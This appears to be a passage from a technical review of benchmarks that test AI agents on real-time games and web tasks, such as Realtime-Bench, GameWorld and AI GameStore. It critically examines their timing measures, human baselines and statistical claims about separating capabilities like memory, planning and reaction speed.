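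Tang and colleagues also argue that streaming models' standing on the wall clock is partly due to fast serving. They report that at high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 fell from third place on the wall clock to fifth on the token clock. But the third-place ranking comes from the first of three runs, and averaged over all three, GPT-Realtime-2 was already fifth on the wall clock. The low-effort results support the argument better, since GPT-Realtime-2 matched Claude on the wall clock but scored only half as high as Claude on the token clock.

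### How the choice of B changes the diagnosis

Realtime-Bench uses B = 64 because it is close to a practical generation speed and leaves room for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. Other values would be just as defensible. Gemini 3.8 Flash generated about 120 tokens per second in the Gomoku example, even counting the time before its first token.

They also ran the six models with other values of B, all at low effort. For Claude Opus 5, the total loss between the paused clock and the wall clock is 46.7 points. How much of it falls on either side of the token clock depends heavily on B:

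| B | Delay for a 200-token answer | Claude's success on the token clock | Loss from paused to token clock | Loss from token to wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.3 seconds | 30% | 32.0 points | 14.7 points |
| 64 | 3.1 seconds | 44% | 18.0 points | 28.7 points |
| 128 | 1.6 seconds | 56% | 6.0 points | 40.7 points |
| Unlimited | None | 62% | None | 46.7 points |

At B = 32, more than two thirds of the loss appears to come from generating too many tokens, but at B = 128, seven eighths of it appears to come from the service. Claude and its provider are the same in both cases, so neither split describes the model alone.

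B also affects the ranking. Kimi-K3 scored 24% at B = 64, behind Claude, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 58% at B = 128, where it tied with Gemini for first place. Its typical answer may have fit into one frame at B = 128 but not at B = 64, which would have made it miss every other screenshot at the lower setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54% and 60% at every setting. A curve over several values of B therefore describes a model better than a score at one value, because it shows how much time pressure it takes to lower the model's performance.

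Small differences on these curves mean little. Each token-clock score appears to come from a single run of 50 tasks, and repeated wall-clock runs with identical settings sometimes differed by 10 or 12 points. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 8%, 22%, 18% and 16% as the time pressure eased, which is hard to explain except as noise. Claude's steady rise from 30% to 62% is much more convincing as a real effect.

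### When more reasoning helps

With the clock paused, higher reasoning effort improved the success rate of all six models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 42% to 58%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 60% to 70%, and Claude Opus 5's from 62% to 70%. More reasoning evidently improves decisions in these tasks when it takes no time.

The token clock removed or reversed that benefit for some models. Claude fell from 44% to 30% and Gemini from 54% to 34%, while Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36%. Kimi's improvement might be real, since a better decision can be worth a delay, but the 12-point gain is no larger than the largest difference between identical runs.

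Tang and colleagues also describe the effect of reasoning on the wall clock as mixed. Their example of an improvement is Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which rose from 6% at low effort to 8% at high effort, but this again comes from the first run. Averaged over all three runs, the model's score fell from 13.3% to 10.7%. Of the nine models tested at both levels, six did worse at high effort, by 2.7 to 7.3 points, and the other three improved by 1.3 points or less. On these tasks, extra reasoning mostly hurt or made no difference when it used real time.

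How long a model should think also varies within a task. In Tetris, a player can compare several positions while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide quickly as it gets close. A fixed setting of low or high effort doesn't allow this adjustment, and the Gomoku example shows that a model may fail to adjust even after noticing the deadline. The researchers suggest training models to weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the risk of acting too late.

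### What went wrong in the failed runs

The clocks show how much time matters but not what happened in a particular run. For that, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra review the failures on the wall clock, with access to the screenshots, the models' recorded reasoning and the timing of every action. It assigned one main cause to each of 2,326 failures:

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example or definition |
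|---|---|---|
| Thinking too long for the time available | 19.0% | Gemini's missed deadline in Gomoku |
| Acting when it should wait, or waiting when it should act | 13.0% | Astra's crash in a driving game |
| Losing track of a change | 9.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol's missed update on a cruise website |
| Unfinished, with no more specific cause | 20.6% | Includes runs that slow servers prevented from finishing |
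| Failing to carry out the intended action | 15.8% | Includes clicking the wrong place and using an invalid format |
| Misunderstanding the task, misreading the screen or reasoning wrongly | 22.6% | Three smaller categories combined |

Tang and colleagues group the first three causes as real-time failures, which make up 41.0% of the total, but this figure is not the share of failures due to slow answers. In the driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to its right. It had time to steer, but it wrongly chose to wait for a second and crashed.

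The cruise task tests speed even less. GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop sales for cancelled departures, and it correctly closed two of them. After 100 seconds, an update to an order reopened one. The model received a screenshot showing the change six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise on sale. It may have misread the screen, or relied on its memory of having closed the departure instead of looking again, and a faster model could easily make the same mistake.

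By the judge's labels, slowness was the main cause of between 19% and 40% of the failures. The range is wide because the first category covers models that think for too long, while runs in which the service responded too slowly are grouped with other unfinished runs.

The faster models, Jev, OpenAI Decisions and Gemini 3.8 Live, have no adjustable reasoning effort and almost never failed by thinking too long. But 26.1% of their failures came from acting at the wrong moment or waiting when they should have acted, compared with 12.7% for the other models at low effort and 9.5% at high effort. These are shares of failures, so removing one cause raises the shares of the others.

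Automatic checks confirmed that each label matched the official result and cited evidence from the correct run, but they cannot show whether the diagnosis is right. The judge was also one of the models tested. It left another 227 failures unlabelled because the evidence was insufficient or contradictory.

Changing the clock gives stronger evidence about individual models. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 failed 84.7% of its attempts under wall-clock timing, and pausing the clock removed a little over half of those failures. Pausing removed almost none of GPT-Realtime-2's failures. An average over all models hides this difference, even if the labels are accurate.

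### People won at games and lost on the web

Between October 29 and November 2, 2026, Tang and colleagues had 27 people attempt the tasks through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Five people tried each task with a mouse and keyboard.

| | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People also saw continuous motion, whereas the agents saw at most one still image per second. If an enemy changes direction between two images, the agent cannot react until the next one, however fast it is. Part of the 40-point gap therefore comes from the harness. Having people play the same games at one frame per second would show how large that part is.

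The web result raises doubts about what those tasks measure. The researchers set out to build tasks that people can do, but people succeeded in only 11 of 150 attempts. Each of the 30 web tasks had five attempts, so at least 19 of them had no successful attempt. The participants reacted quickly in the games, so reaction speed was probably not their main problem on the web tasks.

Tang and colleagues suggest that agents know more than people about such websites and take in detailed instructions faster. The first reason is plausible. The second is less plausible, because people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting and could still see them afterwards. But people first saw the website when the clock started, and had to find their way around it while applying the rules. The agents also received a written list of the elements they could use, which people had to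 find by eye.

The web tasks therefore seem to test reading and keeping track of information under a deadline more than fast reactions. This is useful for an agent that books tickets, but it depends heavily on multi-step reasoning and knowledge of websites. The low human scores mean that web and game scores should not be combined into a single measure of real-time response. They do not make the web tasks invalid, since a deadline that is too short for a person can be reasonable for software.

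In the games, where timing is hardest to separate from success, people were more than twice as good as any agent. The overall averages suggest instead that GPT-6 Astra is better than people at acting in real time, since it succeeded in 43% of all attempts and people in 33%.

Clark wrote in a newsletter that language models are "very bad at low-latency tasks" and that it would be a while before they could play games or take part in auctions on people's behalf. The game scores support this for general-purpose models, but on the web tasks, the best agent succeeded about seven times as often as people did.

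### How old an action is when it takes effect

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark with almost the same name, RealtimeBench, without a hyphen. It has 180 tasks from six types of game. Its agents receive text descriptions of the game instead of images, so it does not test visual grounding. Its scores are not comparable with those from Realtime-Bench, because they measure progress towards a target in each game on a scale from 0 to 100.

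Pan and colleagues distinguish two delays that are easy to confuse. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's answer. Action age is the time from the observation until the action takes effect:

- response latency = time of response − time of observation
- action age = time of action − time of observation

The two differ when the game accepts a new action only at certain moments. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The agent saw that turning left was safe and answered after 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved one square down, and the turn could only take effect at the next move. If the agent saw the board just as the previous move happened, the action was about 1,333 milliseconds old when it took effect, half a second more than the response latency. The snake turned into a deadly square that had not been in its way when the agent saw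 the board.

A small improvement in speed can therefore have a large effect or none. Cutting the response time from 824 to 650 milliseconds would have saved the snake, but cutting it to 700 would not, because the answer would still have missed the first move. Average response latency, which most benchmarks report, does not show whether an agent meets such a deadline. In Realtime-Bench the action takes effect as soon as the model's delay ends, so the two measures coincide.

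RealtimeBench also shows that time pressure can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.1-sol scored higher than Jev in five of the six game types when the games were paused, but it averaged 1.51 to Jev's 13.51 when they were running. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per answer and ate one piece of food in ten games of Snake. Both models received accurate text descriptions, so misreading an image cannot explain the reversal.

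But here too, a slower model beat the fastest one. StartLux 27B took 0.82 seconds and had the highest average score, 16.62, while JevK5 4B took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. Below about a second, the quality of decisions seems to matter more than further speed, at least in these games.

Pan and colleagues then improved Jev's decisions without making it faster. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections with the clock paused and wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before jumping again. Jev followed these rules in new games without further help. After two rounds, its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. Jev's weights, the available actions and the speed of the games did not change, so most of the gain must have come from better choices. This is a practical way to separate slow answers from wrong ones, because it supplies the results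 of slow reasoning in advance and keeps the time pressure in place. It also suggests that an agent can sometimes think well and still act quickly.

A real-time score also depends on how much the harness lets one action accomplish. In *LiveCraft*'s real-time Minecraft tests, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3 on a set of stages when it used screenshots, keyboard and mouse. Its average rose to 51.2 with simple tools instead, and to 98.9 with tools that contain ready-made routines for survival play. An agent that can start a whole routine with one decision needs to decide less often, so slow answers do less harm. It also has to aim and plan less, and *LiveCraft* notes that the routines have little to do with mazes or puzzles.

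### Lumine 2 and an agent trained for real time

The general-purpose models in Realtime-Bench take several seconds to answer because their developers built them mainly for other work. Developers can instead train a model to play at the speed of the game. *Lumine* (2025) described an agent that received five images per second, produced keyboard and mouse actions thirty times per second and stopped to reason only when it needed to. The agent completed missions lasting hours in large 3D games.

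Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports that Lumine's successor finished the main stories of two commercial games, *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. It also finished a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that was not in its training data. The agent works from screen pixels and runs on a single consumer graphics card, which it shares with the game. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, it is built on a nine-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and issues an action every 200 milliseconds.

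This happened a month after Clark's remark about games, but the two results do not conflict. Lumine 2 trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, while the models in Realtime-Bench had no special training for its tasks. Lumine 2 shows that a vision-language agent can see and act fast enough for a modern game, but not that general-purpose models can.

There is also little evidence about reliability. Faisal points out that the published material gives completion times but no success rates or numbers of retries for individual games. Lumine 2 may have died many times, as Gemini's agents did in Minecraft, and a completion time of 23.7 hours includes the time lost to such mistakes but does not show how many there were.

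Lumine 2 finds that low-level control, the moment-to-moment use of keyboard and mouse, is no longer the main obstacle. It attributes the recurring failures to weaknesses in multimodal memory and in-context learning, the ability to learn from the current session without changing the model's weights. For instance, a player who discovers that an enemy is immune to fire should stop using fire on it.

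The agent's design makes this plausible. Lumine 2 keeps 24 seconds of recent history and a longer record that covers several minutes. In a game that lasts a day, a clue from an hour ago is gone unless the screen shows it again. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software may be responsible for some of the apparent forgetting. Testing the agent with longer histories would show how much, provided they did not slow it down. An agent that has to act every 200 milliseconds has little time to search a long memory.

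## GameWorld and AI GameStore: inferring capabilities from results on many games

Finishing a long commercial game, as Lumine 2 did, requires memory recall, grounding, multi-step reasoning and real-time response together, so the result does not show how good the agent is at each. A tester can instead run the same agent on many small games that differ in what they require. If the agent does well on Wordle and badly on Flappy Bird, poor timing is a more likely explanation than poor reasoning. This works only if the games' requirements differ enough to tell the capabilities apart.

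### Thirty-four games scored from their internal state

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 34 browser games, such as 2048, Pac-Man, Flappy Bird and a Minecraft clone, with five tasks for each, 170 in all. The game pauses while the model computes. An agent gets at most 100 actions per task, and an action usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds.

GameWorld tested 13 models through two interfaces. A computer-use agent presses keys and moves the mouse itself. A generalist agent picks a named action, such as "jump", and the harness converts it into the right key press. Five models used both interfaces, so there were 18 agents in total.

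GameWorld reads each score from the game's own variables, such as the number of coins or the player's position, so no scoring program has to interpret the screen. Let b be the score at the start of a task, τ the target, and q the best score the agent reaches at any point. Then

progress = (q − b)/(τ − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If the target is 10 coins and the agent collects 6, loses its last life, restarts and collects 3, its progress is 60% because the best attempt counts. This lets an agent recover from an early mistake. But a lucky attempt also counts in full, and the results include no random-play score to subtract.

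Google's Gemini 3 Flash, run as a generalist agent, did best. It completed 21.2% of the tasks and averaged 41.9% progress, while a novice human player completed 55.3% and averaged 64.1% progress.

| Progress (%) | Weakest agent | Best agent | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade games | 20.3 | 33.5 | 55.5 | 73.9 |
| Platform games | 24.4 | 41.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Puzzles | 26.1 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 77.1 |
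| Runner games | 49.0 | 55.6 | 72.0 | 87.8 |
| Simulations | 1.7 | 21.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| All games | 30.6 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 82.6 |

The human baseline comes from only two postgraduate students in computer science. One, the novice, had never seen the games, while the other, the expert, had studied the rules and practised the controls. Their results show that many of the tasks can be completed within 100 actions. However, their scores are a poor estimate of how an ordinary person would do. The models tested are from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well have narrowed the gap with humans.

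### Five levels, one label per game

To find out why agents fail, Ouyang and colleagues sorted the games into five levels according to the capability they considered the main obstacle in each:

| Level | Main capability | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic control and timing | 3 | Breakout, Core Ball, Stack |
| 2 | Fast reactions | 12 | Flappy Bird, Temple Run 2 |
| 3 | Spatial navigation | 11 | Pac-Man, Snake, Wolfenstein 3D |
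| 4 | Symbolic reasoning and strategy | 5 | 2048, Minesweeper, Tetris, Wordle |
| 5 | Open-world coordination and management | 3 | Minecraft clone, Monkey Mart |

With both interfaces, average progress was highest at levels 4 and 2 and much lower at levels 1 and 5. The researchers conclude that agents are fairly good at strategy and reacting, but weak at basic timing and long tasks.

The result for level 1 is strange because an agent that can't press a key at the right moment should also fail at Flappy Bird, which is in level 2. Something particular to Breakout, Core Ball and Stack may be responsible, or their targets may be harder to reach. Progress scores aren't comparable across games because the designers choose each game's target. If they halved the distance an agent has to run in Temple Run 2, the same agent's score could double.

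The high scores at level 2 are also weak evidence of fast reactions. All eight runner games are at this level, and strong and weak models did about equally well on them. UI-TARS, with only seven billion parameters, reached 52.4% progress and GPT-5.2 reached 52.6%. An agent can probably get about halfway to these targets with very little skill. Since the clock was paused, slow answers could not lower a model's score.

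The evidence from Level 5 is stronger because the human players provide a comparison. In the simulations, which are Level 5's three games and Wolfenstein 3D, the best agent made 21.1% progress and the novice made 62.0% with the same number of actions. Agents are clearly bad at these games, but the results don't show why. Ouyang and colleagues describe results at this level as a mixture of failures in memory, consistency and recovery from errors. In one Minecraft run, the agent collected 90% of the material it needed before its actions ran out, which looks more like inefficiency than forgetting.

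Giving each game a single label avoids the overlapping labels of COMMA, but the games' demands still overlap. Tetris is in level 4 for its strategy, but the player also has to read the board and place each piece before it lands. The five games in level 4 differ from the others in many ways besides how much strategy they need, so their average score can't be taken as a measure of strategy alone. No level is devoted to memory recall.

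### Two turns of history

Ouyang and colleagues tested memory separately by changing how many past turns the harness showed to the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. Each turn included the screenshot, the model's reasoning and its action.

| Past turns shown | Progress with named actions | Progress with keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 28.7 |

They suggest that a longer history helps when it contains meaningful actions such as "jump", and distracts when it contains raw key presses and mouse movements. This is plausible, but the changes are very small. Across ten runs of the whole benchmark with identical settings, the standard deviation of this model's progress was 0.5 points with named actions and 0.7 with keyboard and mouse. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times larger, or about 0.7 and 1.0 points respectively.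 If each figure in the table comes from one run, the rise of 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and the fall of 1.6 is only suggestive.

Even a precise result would be weak evidence about memory recall. Two actions cover at most about one second of play, so the model never received anything older. The model was also one of the weakest agents in the study, and a model that plays badly may not benefit from extra information. Adding the history raised the time per action from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds with named actions and from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds with keyboard and mouse.

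### Why the real-time scores came out higher

GameWorld-RT is a version of the benchmark in which the games keep running while the model computes. Two Qwen models played it through both interfaces, and all four agents did slightly better than with a paused clock:

| Agent | Progress, paused (average of ten runs) | Progress, real time | Seconds per action, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 30.7 | 32.9 | 3.4 |
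| Qwen3-VL-30B, keyboard and mouse | 30.9 | 33.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named actions | 30.1 | 34.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, keyboard and mouse | 30.4 | 33.2 | 6.2 |

Time pressure is very unlikely to have improved the agents' play. The benchmark limits the number of actions, and each action takes up much more game time when the game runs in real time. With the clock paused, 100 actions of 200 to 500 milliseconds add up to 20 to 50 seconds of play. In real time, at 6.2 seconds per action, they last more than ten minutes. The agent therefore has much longer to score, and in some games the score can rise while the agent is still thinking.

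For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores. To measure the harm done by slow answers, a tester would have to give both versions the same amount of game time. In ten minutes of play, an agent in the paused version could then take 1,200 to 3,000 actions, while the larger Qwen model could take only about 100 in real time.

### How AI GameStore rates demands

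A single label per game leaves out most of what the game requires. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead rated each of 100 games on seven capabilities: memory, planning, visual processing, physical reasoning, social reasoning (working out what other characters intend), spatial-temporal coordination (precise, well-timed movement) and world-model learning (discovering a game's hidden rules by playing it). The games are short adaptations of popular App Store and Steam titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from descriptions, and the researchers played them and asked for corrections.

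Three researchers rated every game from 0 to 5 on each capability, using written descriptions of each level. For memory, a game gets 0 if everything the player needs is on the screen, 2 if it resembles a pair-matching card game, and 3 if the player explores a maze but sees only the immediate surroundings. It gets 5 if it depends on details from hours earlier. The raters worked independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement was good overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it was only 0.56 for one capability.

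106 people recruited online each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Each model's score on a game is a percentage of the median human score. The models also got two minutes of play, but the game paused after every second of play while they chose their next actions, and they could keep notes in a scratchpad. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the seven models, averaging about 8% of the human median, but the differences among the top six were not statistically significant.

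The average is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that equalled the median person on half of the games and scored nothing on the rest would average √(100 × 1), or 10%. The models tested made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and mostly reached 10–30% of the human level on the others. The average also depends on the 1% minimum. If GPT-5.2 scored zero on 35 games, a minimum of 0.1% would reduce its average from 8.3% to 3.7%.

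To compare capabilities, Ying and colleagues averaged the models' scores on games rated at or above a threshold for each capability. They did this with three thresholds. Scores were lowest on games that demand memory, planning or world-model learning, and they fell significantly as games required more planning or social reasoning. The researchers infer that models have trouble retaining information over time, even with a scratchpad.

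### How few of the games test memory

The average memory rating is only 0.20. If all the ratings are whole numbers, the 100 games have a total of 20 points, so at most ten games can have a rating of 2 or more, and at most six a rating of 3 or more. Every game that requires memory requires another capability at least as much, so a model with perfect recall could still fail all of them.

Ying and colleagues also grouped the games by their highest-rated capability, and these averages cover 98 of the 100:

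| Highest-rated capability | Games | Models' average score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| No single highest capability | 29 | 4.7 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0 | |

AI GameStore's results suggest a serious weakness in planning, but the average comes from four games, and GameWorld's results suggest nearly the opposite. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, made 56.2% progress on GameWorld's puzzles, not far behind the novice's 63.1%. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, because models were probably trained on a great deal of text about the famous games 2048, Tetris, Minesweeper and Wordle, while AI GameStore's adaptations have new levels and sometimes new controls. Whatever the cause,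 a planning score on one collection of games would be a poor predictor of the score on the other.

The models also did worse on games that demand more capabilities, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that models have difficulty combining them. But scores would drop even if combining them were easy, because the chance of meeting all the demands is the product of the chances of meeting each one, as in the kettle task. Only a drop larger than this would show a separate difficulty with combining capabilities.

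To check the ratings, the researchers compared the seven models' rankings on each capability with their rankings on a related outside benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.82 between planning games and Blocksworld, a test of planning, and 0.70 between memory games and BABILong, a test of finding facts in long texts. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the memory result is not significant. The overall ranking had a 0.94 correlation with a general index of model ability, so stronger models tended to do better at everything. The evidence for a separate memory score would be better if the memory ranking matched BABILong more closely than Blocksworld, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

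### How much of the gap comes from reaction time

AI GameStore pauses the game while the model answers, so slow answers don't use up game time, but the model still can't react quickly. At each pause, it chooses its key presses for the next second in five steps of 0.2 seconds. If an obstacle appears just after the game resumes, the model cannot respond until the next pause. The human players, by contrast, saw 60 frames per second.

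Ying and colleagues argue that this explains little of the gap between models and people. On games rated 2 or lower for spatial-temporal coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based games, the models averaged between 5.9% and 8.2% of the human median, about the same as on all 100 games.

This is convincing evidence that slow reactions are not the only problem, since the models also did badly where reactions hardly matter. It is weaker evidence that reaction time matters little in fast games. Models may struggle with puzzles because of planning and with action games because of the one-second delay, and could still average the same score on both. The table above gives the researchers some support, because the models did not do worst on games dominated by coordination. A direct test would pause the same games every 0.2 seconds instead of every second. If scores on action games then rose sharply,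 reaction time would account for much of the gap there.

### When two demands rise together

Ratings on several capabilities allow a tester to estimate the effect of each one by regression, a method that finds the combination of effects that best fits the scores. This fails if the demands always rise together. Suppose a model plays three invented games, A, B and C, in which the memory and planning ratings are equal:

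| Game | Memory rating | Planning rating | Actual score | Predicted if only memory matters | Predicted if only planning matters | Predicted if both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 1 | Not yet played | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The first explanation subtracts 20 points from 100 for each point of memory demand, the second subtracts 20 for each point of planning demand, and the third subtracts 10 for each point of either. All three fit games A to C exactly. A hundred more games with equal memory and planning ratings would not help the tester choose among them, but game D would, which could be a card game with many pairs to remember and nothing to plan.

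In practice, two demands rarely match exactly, so the regression can estimate their separate effects, though imprecisely. A correlation of r between the two demands multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²), called the variance inflation factor. This factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. At 0.9, the tester needs about five times as many games to get the same precision as with uncorrelated demands.

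Ying and colleagues tried such a regression on their seven ratings and found it "not robust", because 100 games were too few and some capabilities rarely appeared. They propose looking for games with the missing combinations of demands. Such games may be hard to find among popular titles. *Orak* (2025), another benchmark that rates the demands of video games, notes that designers usually make games that require many abilities at once.

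Generating the games makes it easier to separate the demands. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to create 2,000 text-based betting games, then picked 50 one at a time, always choosing the game least like those already picked. They measured five demands, including how much the best move depends on what happens later, by simulating play instead of asking people for ratings. No two demands had a correlation above 0.50, and the largest variance inflation factor was 2.0.

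Twelve models played one another, and the regression estimated how each model's advantage changed with each demand. Of the 60 estimates, 11 were statistically significant, including six for dependence on later events. This is a much firmer basis for saying that models differ in a particular ability. But the games, though carefully chosen, did not completely separate dependence on later events from the size of the game. A single pattern accounted for 38% of the variation across games, and it was closely related to both demands (0.73 for dependence on later events and 0.65 for size).

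### Whether the capabilities separate in models

Separating two abilities requires models with different relative strengths, as well as games that differ enough. If every model that is good at planning is equally good at memory recall, the rankings can't show that these are two abilities, whichever games are used. Factor analysis tests for this by looking for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together.

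In language models, a single factor usually explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the main component explains 79.4% among frontier models. However, a 2023 analysis of 29 models identified three factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

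Studies of vision-language models suggest a little more separation between capabilities. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) also found a dominant general factor, which the researchers had to remove before they could look for more specific ones. In *DatBench* (2026), the scores of 26 models formed two clusters, one for mathematics, charts and general questions and the other for reading text, spatial questions and diagrams. Using more computation when answering improved reasoning but hurt perception, which is further evidence that the two are distinct.

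Small samples can make such results very unstable. In *Visual Room 2.0* (2025), perception and cognition scores across ten models had an ordinary correlation of 0.81 but a rank correlation of only 0.15. A few very strong or very weak models can produce this gap, even if the other models' rankings on the two scores are unrelated. AI GameStore and GameWorld also used small samples, of seven and thirteen models.

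Groups of tests that make sense for people may not make sense for models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tests, grouped under headings such as working memory and cognitive control. It then predicted each model family's score on one test from its scores on the others. Using these groups helped the predictions no more than using random groups. But the text versions often left the material to be remembered in view, so the memory tests may not have required much memory.

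Item response theory works with individual questions instead of total scores. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, applied this method to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. Their simulations showed that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, though not small differences between subjects.

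Desai and colleagues used a related test that would suit collections of games. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once using a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict the hidden answers better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. A tester could compare GameWorld's levels in the same way, but would need many more than 13 models.

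No study of this kind appears to have tested memory recall, grounding, multi-step reasoning and real-time response together in vision-language agents. The nearest attempt is *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which broke down a table of scores on games and ordinary benchmarks into a few hidden abilities. One resembled language and general knowledge, and another programming. *lmgame-Bench* warns that the breakdown is not unique, so a different set of abilities could reproduce the same scores.

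A strong general factor does not prove that a model has only one ability. Children's height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a school because both increase with age, though they are different things. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to improve at everything, so the results of factor analysis may reflect how companies build models more than how the models work. A tester can avoid this problem by changing the task for a single model. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) takes a step in this direction by dividing ability into a base part and parts for text, images and their combination. The format of the question determines which parts count.

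Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, used a search game in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes and the player should not reopen a box known to be empty. The harness supplies the full history of moves, so the player has to use this information but doesn't have to remember it. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 when the harness also described the same state in words. Evidently it could keep track of the boxes well but had trouble reading them from the image. The researchers also counted two kinds of error. Choosing a box that doesn't exist suggests a grounding problem, while reopening an empty one suggests a failure to keep track. Weaker models made more errors of the first kind and stronger models more of the second, although a model that misreads the image can also reopen an empty box.
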